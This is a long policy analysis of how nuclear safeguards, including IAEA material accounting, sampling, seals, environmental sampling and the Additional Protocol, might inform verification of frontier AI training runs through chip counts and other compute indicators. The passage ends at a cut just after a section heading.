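# Verifying frontier AI training with a few signals or with broad monitoring: what nuclear safeguards suggest

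## What inspectors would have to verify in each field

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) independently checks whether states are keeping their legal commitments not to turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons or other explosives. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers, run cameras inside nuclear plants and compare what they find with what the state has reported. The IAEA calls these technical measures safeguards.

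Some governments and researchers want AI rules that outsiders could check in a similar way. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialized chips, and several proposals would require these companies, or the states that host them, to declare their largest training runs. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declarations were true. A few measurements of computing hardware might be enough, or inspectors might need broad surveillance of the companies, their customers and their staff.

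*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the people who have looked to the IAEA as a model. It also reports the objection that the agency grew out of an agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that no such agreement yet exists for AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

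### What a state promises the IAEA

Most of the IAEA's authority to inspect comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed never to make them and to let the IAEA check. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material (in practice mostly uranium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, including any it controls abroad. The IAEA may use the checks only to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

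Each state must keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency tests those accounts with independent measurements and observations. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors visit the declared sites to measure the material and check the layout of the buildings. Surveillance equipment also covers the facilities. If a fuel plant reports a certain number of kilograms in a store, inspectors check whether that amount is there, but they don't have to monitor the plant's engineers outside work. The agency defines how much material is enough to matter (a "significant quantity") and tests each site's books by balancing what came in against what went out and what remains.

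Under the IAEA model text, the agency may demand only the minimum information it needs to apply safeguards. It has to protect commercial secrets and avoid undue interference in how facilities run. A state can keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it but need not receive a copy. Inspectors are supposed to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle where nuclear material could readily be made into a weapon. Mining and ore processing fall outside safeguards.

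Not every state has made this promise. VCDNP (2024), a Vienna center for research on non-proliferation, lists three types of agreement: comprehensive, item-specific and voluntary-offer. In 2023 the agency applied safeguards in 189 states, 181 of them under comprehensive agreements, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An item-specific agreement covers only the material or facilities it names. Voluntary-offer agreements are for the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the US), and they let the agency inspect only facilities the state has put forward.

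The numbers understate how awkward that exception is for AI. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) describes the US and China as the two dominant players in AI development, and both are voluntary-offer states. A verifier modeled on comprehensive safeguards would ask them for something neither has granted the IAEA.

Even the minimum of information takes a lot of work to verify. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which are useful because they aren't part of any state's accounts, and those accounts can be accurate but incomplete.

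### Correct, and complete

Suppose a tax inspector visits a café whose owner has declared the takings from the till. If the till receipts add up to the amount on the tax return, the declaration is correct. But the owner may also keep a cash box under the counter, which the receipts would not show. To check that the declaration is complete, the inspector needs other evidence, such as how much coffee the café bought, how full the tables were, or what a former waiter remembers.

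The IAEA judges states' declarations on correctness, meaning that declared nuclear material has stayed where it belongs, and completeness, meaning that there is no undeclared material. In 1995, four years after the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq, the agency's board reaffirmed that verification under comprehensive agreements should cover both, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). Many states have since also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and locations.

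The café's problem is much the same in AI. If a company declares 20,000 chips in a data center and an inspector counts 20,000, the count confirms the declaration but does not show whether the company has a second data center that it never declared.

### Why chips are the thing to count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers, while inference runs the finished model to answer people's requests. Both need enormous amounts of arithmetic, which companies do on AI accelerators, chips built for that kind of calculation. "Compute" usually means either the arithmetic or the hardware that performs it.

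Two units with confusingly similar names measure it. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic operations performed in total, as a car's odometer counts miles. FLOP/s is the speed, the number of operations per second. Take a chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, so assume 40 percent of it. Then 10,000 such chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform

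10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A company with 100,000 chips would get there in nine days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how fast they are, can calculate the most computing it could have done in a given period. In the example, the maximum is about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, at full rated speed. The count alone cannot show how much of that capacity went into training, or whether it all went into one model.

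Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case for governing AI through compute, arguing that the other ingredients are harder to control. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and pass it on, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can deny to someone. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips together in data centers that draw a great deal of power. The quantity of computing is also easy to measure and report. A small number of firms dominate the key steps of chip production, so a register of chips would have to begin at only a few places.

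The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats most of these reasons and adds that outsiders cannot reliably verify a model's properties with current techniques for looking inside it. Even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. Inspectors would therefore measure compute partly as a substitute for what people worry about, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

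Uranium and plutonium are much more closely tied to the danger of nuclear weapons than chips are to the danger of frontier AI. As Baker explains, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb, and the material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and gives off radiation. A chip gives off heat like any other electronics. The same chip can train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and an inspector who examines it afterward will see no difference. By contrast, using uranium in a reactor changes its composition, so the material carries some record of its use. Nuclear inspectors can therefore learn a great deal from where the material is and what it is made of, while AI inspectors would need to know where the chips are and, separately, what they were used for.

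Sastry and colleagues also concede that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, that some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Their argument therefore supports checking very large training runs, but not controlling AI in general.

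### The rule, and two ways to break it

A measurement is useful only if there is a rule to check it against. The reference rule for comparing AI with nuclear safeguards is that every training run above a set amount of compute must be declared.

Real proposals come close to the reference rule, which only requires developers to report training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check for that notice before granting access. Other proposals are stricter. Baker imagines requiring advance approval from an independent safety auditor for training runs with certain high-risk characteristics, such as exceeding a compute threshold, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* gives the example of a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train new models.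 These stricter rules still depend on reporting, because an auditor cannot approve a run that nobody has reported.

A developer could break the rule on chips that inspectors already know about, by passing training off as inference or by reporting one large run as several small ones. It could also train on chips it never declared. Counting the chips at a declared site can rule out a disguised run there only if the site is too small to have reached the threshold in the time available. A big data center could have far exceeded the threshold, so a chip count can't show whether it did. Nor can a count at a declared site reveal chips hidden elsewhere.

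### Targeted indicators and bulk monitoring

Inspectors could collect many kinds of evidence about whether developers follow a rule on frontier AI training, and some kinds expose far more than others. A targeted indicator is a defined measurement, taken at a set point, that bears directly on whether someone is following the rule. Bulk monitoring is continuous or wide collection of data about developers, users or workloads, which is searched afterwards for signs of a violation. Where a measure falls between these two depends largely on what inspectors collect, from whom, and whether a specific rule defines the item in advance.

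| Measure | What inspectors collect | From whom | Does a specific rule define it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Number, type and location of AI chips | Owners of declared data centers | Yes |
| Power meter at a site | Electricity use over time | The operator of that site | Yes, if the rule fixes where the meter sits and how finely it records |
| Identity checks on all cloud customers | Names and ownership | Everyone who rents computing | In part; most customers could never reach the threshold |
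| Logs of every workload | What ran, when and for whom | All operators, and through them their customers | No; the search comes after the collection |
| Monitoring of researchers | Messages, travel, changes of job | Individual people | No |

It is easy to judge how intrusive a chip count or the monitoring of researchers would be, but the intrusiveness of a power meter depends a good deal on its settings. A monthly total shows little more than an electricity bill would. Finer readings reveal more, and the Lowy Institute points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Inspectors want to know this, and competitors might too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes tamper-detecting meters and points out that they cannot confirm the content of a computation, which limits verification but reassures the company.

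Identity checks collect little information about each person but cover many people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites as precedents the checks that airlines already run on passenger lists and banks on their customers. Its own scheme, however, requires a check only when someone requests large-scale computing. This condition makes the measure mostly targeted rather than broad, because a student who rents a single chip for an afternoon would not be checked.

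Workload logs come from fewer parties but contain far more information. A complete log could expose a company's research plans and its customers' business. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial information and threats to personal privacy among the risks of compute governance, but they still include workload monitoring among their options, provided it preserves privacy. To limit exposure, operators could keep the logs and let inspectors examine a sample on site, much as IAEA inspectors examine sensitive design information on the state's premises.

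A FLOP threshold does not show which of a researcher's messages or journeys are relevant, so anyone monitoring researchers has to collect information first and decide later what it means. People can still be valuable sources. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protections among its four routes to verification, and an employee who chooses to report an undeclared training run gives inspectors a specific lead without anyone having to read all the staff's mail.

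## How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accounting to financial bookkeeping but warns that the two differ greatly. One difference is that a bank can count its money exactly, while a plant that handles plutonium powder has to weigh and analyze it, and every measurement has some error.

The IAEA (2014) told its governing board that accounting for nuclear material, and checking the accounts on site, would remain at the core of safeguards even as the agency gave more weight to each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

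### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, or about half a liter as solid metal. The figure allows for material lost while making the bomb, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

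For uranium, the significant quantity depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and power-reactor fuel typically contains about 4 percent. At 20 percent or more, the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched and treats it as directly usable in a weapon. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium but 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

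The agency also estimates conversion times, or how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. These estimates assume that the state has already built the workshops, practiced with dummy parts and made everything else the weapon needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals that the agency set alongside these estimates.

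| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or in other unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

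The amount and the deadline determine most of an inspector's work. Inspectors must be able to detect within a month that 8 kg of separated plutonium is missing, so they need to visit a plutonium store about once a month. A yearly check can be enough for low-enriched fuel. The agency may accept longer deadlines in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

According to Cochran, an advisory group of outside experts proposed the significant quantities in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. Cochran argues that they are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had earlier proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would make the plutonium figure 1 kg. Oddly, the same stock of uranium can also count as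 more significant quantities after further enrichment. A state with 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent has about 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities.

The deadlines have a similar problem. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to shape plutonium metal into weapon parts, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be too late. To check that estimate, Cochran calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. In Cochran's view, even a month would leave too little time for the agency to report a loss and for diplomats to respond. Cochran also says that tight budgets and reluctant member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

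### Dividing a plant into areas

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas so that the material in each one can be accounted for. For each area, the operator must be able to measure every transfer in or out and, when necessary, determine how much material is inside. Operators and inspectors take these measurements at key measurement points, such as a storeroom or the tank in which a plant first measures dissolved fuel.

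The agency is supposed to relate the size of an area to how accurately it can account for the material there. If a step in the process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a special area around that step alone. The accounts then depend on what enters and leaves the area, which can limit what inspectors need to see.

The operator keeps a running total of the material in each area, called the book inventory. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory by listing and measuring all the material that is actually there. IAEA inspectors come during or soon after this count to test it. They also visit between counts to meet the shorter deadlines.

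A state could try to fool an inspector by borrowing material from another site for the day of the count. The IAEA can inspect both sites at the same time, or close together, so that the same material isn't counted twice.

### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the operator works out the difference between what the books say should be there and what the count found. This is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

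MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships out 190 kg and finds 48.8 kg at the end. It should have 50 kg left according to its records, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.2 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the plant had found more than it expected.

Whether 1.2 kg is worrying depends on how good the measurements are. Say the standard errors are 0.4 kg for the opening inventory, 1.0 kg for receipts, 0.95 kg for shipments and 0.5 kg for the closing inventory. If the errors are independent of one another, the standard error of MUF is

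σ = √(0.4² + 1.0² + 0.95² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.5 kg.

A gap of 1.2 kg is smaller than one standard error, so measurement error alone could easily explain it. A gap of 5 kg would be more than three standard errors, and inspectors would have to look for another cause.

Repeated measurement reduces random errors, which go in both directions and average out, but not systematic errors, such as a scale that always reads 0.5 percent low. If the operator uses that scale for receipts but not for other measurements, the recorded receipts will be too low, and a little plutonium could disappear each year without showing up in material unaccounted for (MUF).

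The MUF that inspectors should expect depends on the kind of plant. At an item facility, such as most reactors, the material stays in closed units like fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods). Inspectors can count and identify these units, so MUF should be zero. If it isn't, someone has made a mistake or something is missing. At a bulk-handling plant, workers dissolve, mix, grind or repackage the material. Some of it sticks to pipes and some goes out with the waste, so the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF.

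The glossary lists the error the agency expects when different kinds of bulk plants balance their material accounts, as a share of the material involved. The expected error is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, in which a plant extracts plutonium from used fuel. It is 25 percent for separate waste stores. These values date from the 1970s.

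A state has two basic ways to hide a diversion in its accounts. It can let the missing material show up in MUF and hope it passes for measurement error. Or it can leave the records unchanged, so that they still list plutonium in a container that is now empty. MUF would then look normal, and only an inspector who measured that container would notice. The IAEA therefore needs both accurate balances and its own measurements of individual containers.

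### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they measure a random sample, large enough to give them a good chance of noticing that a significant quantity is missing. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check, n, is

n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>).

Here N is the number of items, d is the number that must be false for a significant quantity to be missing, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. If inspectors check n of the N items, they miss any given false one with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

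Take a store of 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so d is 4. If the agency accepts a 10 percent chance of missing the diversion, then n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/4</sup>) ≈ 87.5, which inspectors round up to 88. The IAEA commonly uses three levels of detection probability, and the work rises steeply between them:

| Chance of picking at least one empty container | Containers to check, out of 200 |
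|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 |
| 50 percent | 32 |
| 90 percent | 88 |

The share of containers that inspectors need to check depends mostly on how many the state would have to empty. If the same 400 kg of plutonium were in 4,000 containers of 100 g each, the state would need to empty 80 of them, and inspectors could have a 90 percent chance of detection by checking 114, under 3 percent of the total. Sampling therefore works best on large numbers of small items, which is why it suits chips in a data center.

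A state trying to avoid detection would take some plutonium from more containers rather than empty a few. It could get 8 kg by taking half the plutonium from eight containers or 2 percent from all 200. The more widely the state spreads the diversion, the fewer containers inspectors need to check, but the more precise each check has to be. An instrument that measures radiation through the container wall easily detects an empty container. Nuclear Engineering International reports that such instruments have errors of roughly 1 to 10 percent, so many of them would miss a 2 percent shortfall. To detect a shortfall that small, inspectors send samples to a laboratory for chemical and physical analysis, which reduces the error to between 0.1 and 1 percent. The IAEA can combine these methods, checking many containers quickly and a few more slowly and precisely.

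### What seals and cameras save

After checking 88 containers, inspectors can avoid repeating the work a month later by sealing the store and pointing a camera at the door. On the next visit, they check that the seal is intact and review the recording. If nobody has opened the store, the earlier measurements still hold. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and the measures that provide it are containment and surveillance.

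Some seals are simple devices with a unique number and surface markings, which inspectors examine for signs of tampering. Others are electronic and log each time someone opens or closes them. The container matters as much as the seal, because someone could remove a wall and leave the seal intact. For material that is hard to measure again, the agency normally uses two separate methods in case one fails.

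Seals save inspectors a lot of work at reactors. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, and inspectors can't measure the fuel in a running core. If they sealed the reactor after their last check, they can rely on the seal until the operator next opens the core.

A broken seal does not prove diversion, because a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors check whether material is missing by measuring it again, so seals and cameras can reduce the number of measurements but cannot replace them. Seals and cameras are also less useful where the material is constantly moving.

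### The arithmetic of a large reprocessing plant

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 percent of that fuel is plutonium, so about 8,000 kg would pass through the plant annually. Johnson (2009), who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, calculates in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* that a 1 percent error in accounting for this plutonium would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

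The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, they raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. If the true loss were exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push MUF below that limit half the time. For inspectors to catch a loss 95 percent of the time, it has to exceed the limit by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kg.

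| Plutonium actually missing in a year | Chance that MUF raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5 percent |
| 8 kg (1 significant quantity) | 6 percent |
| 80 kg (10) | 26 percent |
| 132 kg (about 16) | 50 percent |
| 263 kg (about 33) | 95 percent |

If one bomb's worth disappeared, then, the annual balance would be barely more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing were missing. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kg as the detectable loss at a plant of this size, which is still more than 30 significant quantities. The same formula produces that figure if the fuel contains about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium instead of 8. If the limit on false alarms is tightened to 1 percent, which the glossary gives as a typical value, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg.

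The main difficulty is the size of the plant, because measurement error grows with the amount of material processed while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a German plant at Karlsruhe that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 1 percent error, the smallest loss that could be detected there would be about 10 kg, close to the IAEA's goal.

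In theory, more frequent balances would make smaller losses detectable. Rokkasho at full capacity would process about 154 kg of plutonium in a week. If the error stayed at 1 percent, and leaving aside the material inside the pipes and tanks, the detectable loss would be about 5 kg. But a full physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, according to Kuperman and colleagues, partly because workers have to clean out the equipment. For weekly balances, the operator would therefore have to estimate what is in the pipes, which adds error. Weekly tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year. And a single week's balance would be unlikely to detect someone taking about 150 g a week, which is enough to collect 8 kg in a year.

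### Is timely detection out of reach?

Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards at bulk-handling plants cannot come close to giving timely warning that one bomb's worth of material is missing. The IAEA's advisers had recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with fewer than 5 percent false alarms. The agency acknowledged that it could not meet this standard and adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. Cochran largely agrees and estimates that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could remove a significant quantity undetected in about a month.

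The historical cases in Kuperman and colleagues' paper suggest that this problem has also occurred in practice. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The method for measuring this residue was so imprecise that the IAEA could not rule out the loss of at least one significant quantity. The agency asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator agreed only after an American advocacy group made the dispute public. The cleanup and new equipment cost $100 million, and the operator did not report that MUF was below 10 kg until late 1996.

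In 2003, Japan admitted that its older reprocessing plant, in Tokai, had measured a cumulative 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in used fuel. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element and 12 kg was still in the metal casings of the fuel. Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

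At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak went unnoticed in the accounts for eight months, although the plant was under the safeguards of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, whose deadlines match the IAEA's. The company's accounting staff then saw that the amounts shipped and received no longer matched, and the company found the leak about a month later. The accounts worked better than the plant's safety detectors, several of which were faulty, but were far too slow to meet a one-month deadline.

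None of these cases involved a known theft or diversion, and Kuperman and colleagues accept that Japan appeared to cooperate in good faith. But they show that a large MUF can take years to explain even when nobody is suspected of cheating. A state trying to hide a diversion could also blame material stuck in gloveboxes and poorly measured waste. This is arguably a more serious weakness than the 246 kg figure, which describes only what the yearly balance can detect by itself.

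### What the IAEA adds to the accounts

The IAEA also requires assurance from measures beyond the balance. Johnson gives the 80 kg error as the reason, and says inspectors could carry out many of these measures on random visits at short notice. The IAEA's guide for designers of reprocessing plants describes several of them. Inspectors compare the building with its design drawings to look for hidden ways of processing material. Unattended radiation detectors track material as it moves, and other instruments record operating data such as pressure and temperature.

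These measures are used to detect the act of removing material rather than the resulting shortfall. To take 8 kg of plutonium out of a reprocessing line, someone has to open a valve, draw liquid from a tank or change a flow. The loss would be too small to distinguish from the error in the yearly balance, but a sensor might show the tank's level falling when the operator had declared no transfer. *Safeguarding the next generation reprocessing plants*, by Bakel, Burr and colleagues, examines diversions of exactly 8 kg to demonstrate the value of this kind of monitoring, but doesn't present its scenarios as likely.

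An early version helped at Karlsruhe. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors copied events by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm what the operator had declared. The operator owned the charts and could in principle have faked them, but would have had to fake many at once and make them all agree.

At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends production data to an electronic mailbox almost as the work happens, and inspectors may then arrive at short notice on a random date. The operator therefore has to declare its production before knowing whether inspectors will come.

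Kuperman and colleagues are not satisfied, because cameras and seals can't cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant, and in 2014 the IAEA had not yet put Johnson's complementary measures in place at Rokkasho. One of the plant's monitoring systems had an error of 6 percent. To save money, the agency also shared a laboratory there with the operator, which raised the risk of tampering. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the extra measures have closed the gap. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), inspectors still have minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but the agency's annual report no longer shows how well they meet them.

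At large bulk plants, the IAEA collects much more than a few measurements a year. It moved toward continuous monitoring because its main measurement was too weak. But the monitoring follows one kind of material through one declared plant and wouldn't reveal a secret plant elsewhere.

### Why the measurements are worth having

Despite these problems, a plutonium balance has advantages over most kinds of evidence. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or a rarer substitute that the IAEA also tracks. A missing 8 kg of plutonium therefore matters whatever the state says about its intentions.

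Inspectors can also check the operator's figures by taking their own measurements, though this practice took time to develop. At the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied readings from the operator's instruments. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plant's commercial customers began sending samples to their own laboratories to make sure they got their plutonium back. The IAEA later began sending samples to its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria. If the operator's and inspector's measurements of the same container differ by more than their instruments can explain, that difference alone is evidence of a problem.

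The IAEA can also estimate the size of the measurement error, because it has compared operators' measurements with its inspectors' over many inspections. The estimate can be wrong if the agency doesn't know all the causes of error. At Karlsruhe, for example, it learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so bits of undissolved fuel, and any plutonium in them, never entered the accounts. But when the error is known, anyone can calculate how large a loss could go unnoticed, as the critics of Rokkasho did, and the agency can decide where it needs another sensor or a second measurement.

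## What accounting missed and how safeguards widened

Until 1991, the IAEA spent nearly all its effort checking declared material at declared sites, although most of its agreements also covered material that a state had failed to declare. An AI verifier that relied on a few measurements at declared data centers would resemble the IAEA before 1991.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the highly enriched fuel and found all of it.

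Meanwhile, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites unknown to the agency, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb. They enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to bend a beam of uranium and separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The US had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few people were looking for them. Iraq built a calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and supplied it with uranium that it kept out of the accounts, so inspectors could not have discovered the plant by checking the accounts at Tuwaitha, however carefully they did so.

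The agency found the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. Even then, Iraq tried to hide the calutrons. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

After invading Kuwait, Iraq also started a crash program to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its declared reactor fuel, relying on the gap of about six months between inspections. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and the agency didn't learn of the plan until 1995. More frequent inspections could have dealt with this scheme, but more visits to Tuwaitha would not have uncovered the calutrons at Tarmiya.

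### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from used fuel only once, in March 1990. It reported obtaining about 90 grams, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the building where the work had taken place. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms still left, the time since separation is

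t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A/P) years.

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year ago, and 0.10 means about two years ago. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in March 1990, all the samples should have given that date. Instead, they pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, and the isotopes in the waste didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

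The samples showed that the declaration was false but couldn't show how much plutonium was missing from it. To estimate the total, the agency needed more of the waste. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden waste at two undeclared sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply. After a decade of deals and disputes, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

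Detection worked better here than in Iraq. A few laboratory measurements exposed a false declaration within months. But the inspectors had been allowed into the right building, and they needed intelligence from another government to know where to look next.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993, the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards planned to take two years. Its staff sorted possible improvements by whether the agency already had the legal authority to make them. The agency could introduce some at once under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. Others needed each state's consent, and the agency put these into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997.

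A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about much more than nuclear material. It declares its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, even when it involves no nuclear material, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, the factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, and its exports of specialized equipment. It also describes its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two for a building on a site where they are already working. The state may shield commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment.

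These declarations make a secret program harder to hide because they have to agree with one another. If one country reports exporting a certain type of steel and the buyer reports no use for it, the agency can ask about the mismatch. With such declarations, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked what went on in the buildings next to the reactors.

States can refuse the Additional Protocol. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 47 had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

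### Dust, satellite images and newspapers

Work with uranium or plutonium leaves dust that is very hard to clean up completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with small squares of cotton, and laboratories search the cloth for single particles and measure their isotopes. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, but that is enough to determine how enriched the uranium is. A plant that has declared enrichment to 5 percent should not have particles enriched to 60 percent on its equipment.

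Environmental sampling has become as routine as sampling nuclear material. In 2023, the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material.

The results can still be ambiguous. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had never made any and blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The agency compared the particles with parts from Pakistan and concluded that Iran's explanation was probably right for most of them. A particle shows either that uranium of a certain kind was once there or that something carried it in from elsewhere, so someone has to investigate.

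The agency also buys satellite images. It acquired 1,768 in 2023 and, by Xinhua's count, more than 2,800 in 2025, while the number of field verifications fell slightly. Images can show a new building, a cooling tower that has started to steam, or trucks at a tunnel entrance.

Public sources fill some of the remaining gaps. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's Open Source Information System, which searches the web for keywords related to the nuclear fuel cycle. It adds news reports, government publications, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. The system tags each item by country and facility and automatically estimates its relevance. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their assigned countries.

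A cotton swipe is a targeted indicator, except that nobody can say in advance where inspectors should take it. The agency collects trade data, images and news partly to choose the place. Some of that collection amounts to bulk monitoring, but the information is mostly about states, facilities and companies, and much of it is already public.

### Judging a state as a whole

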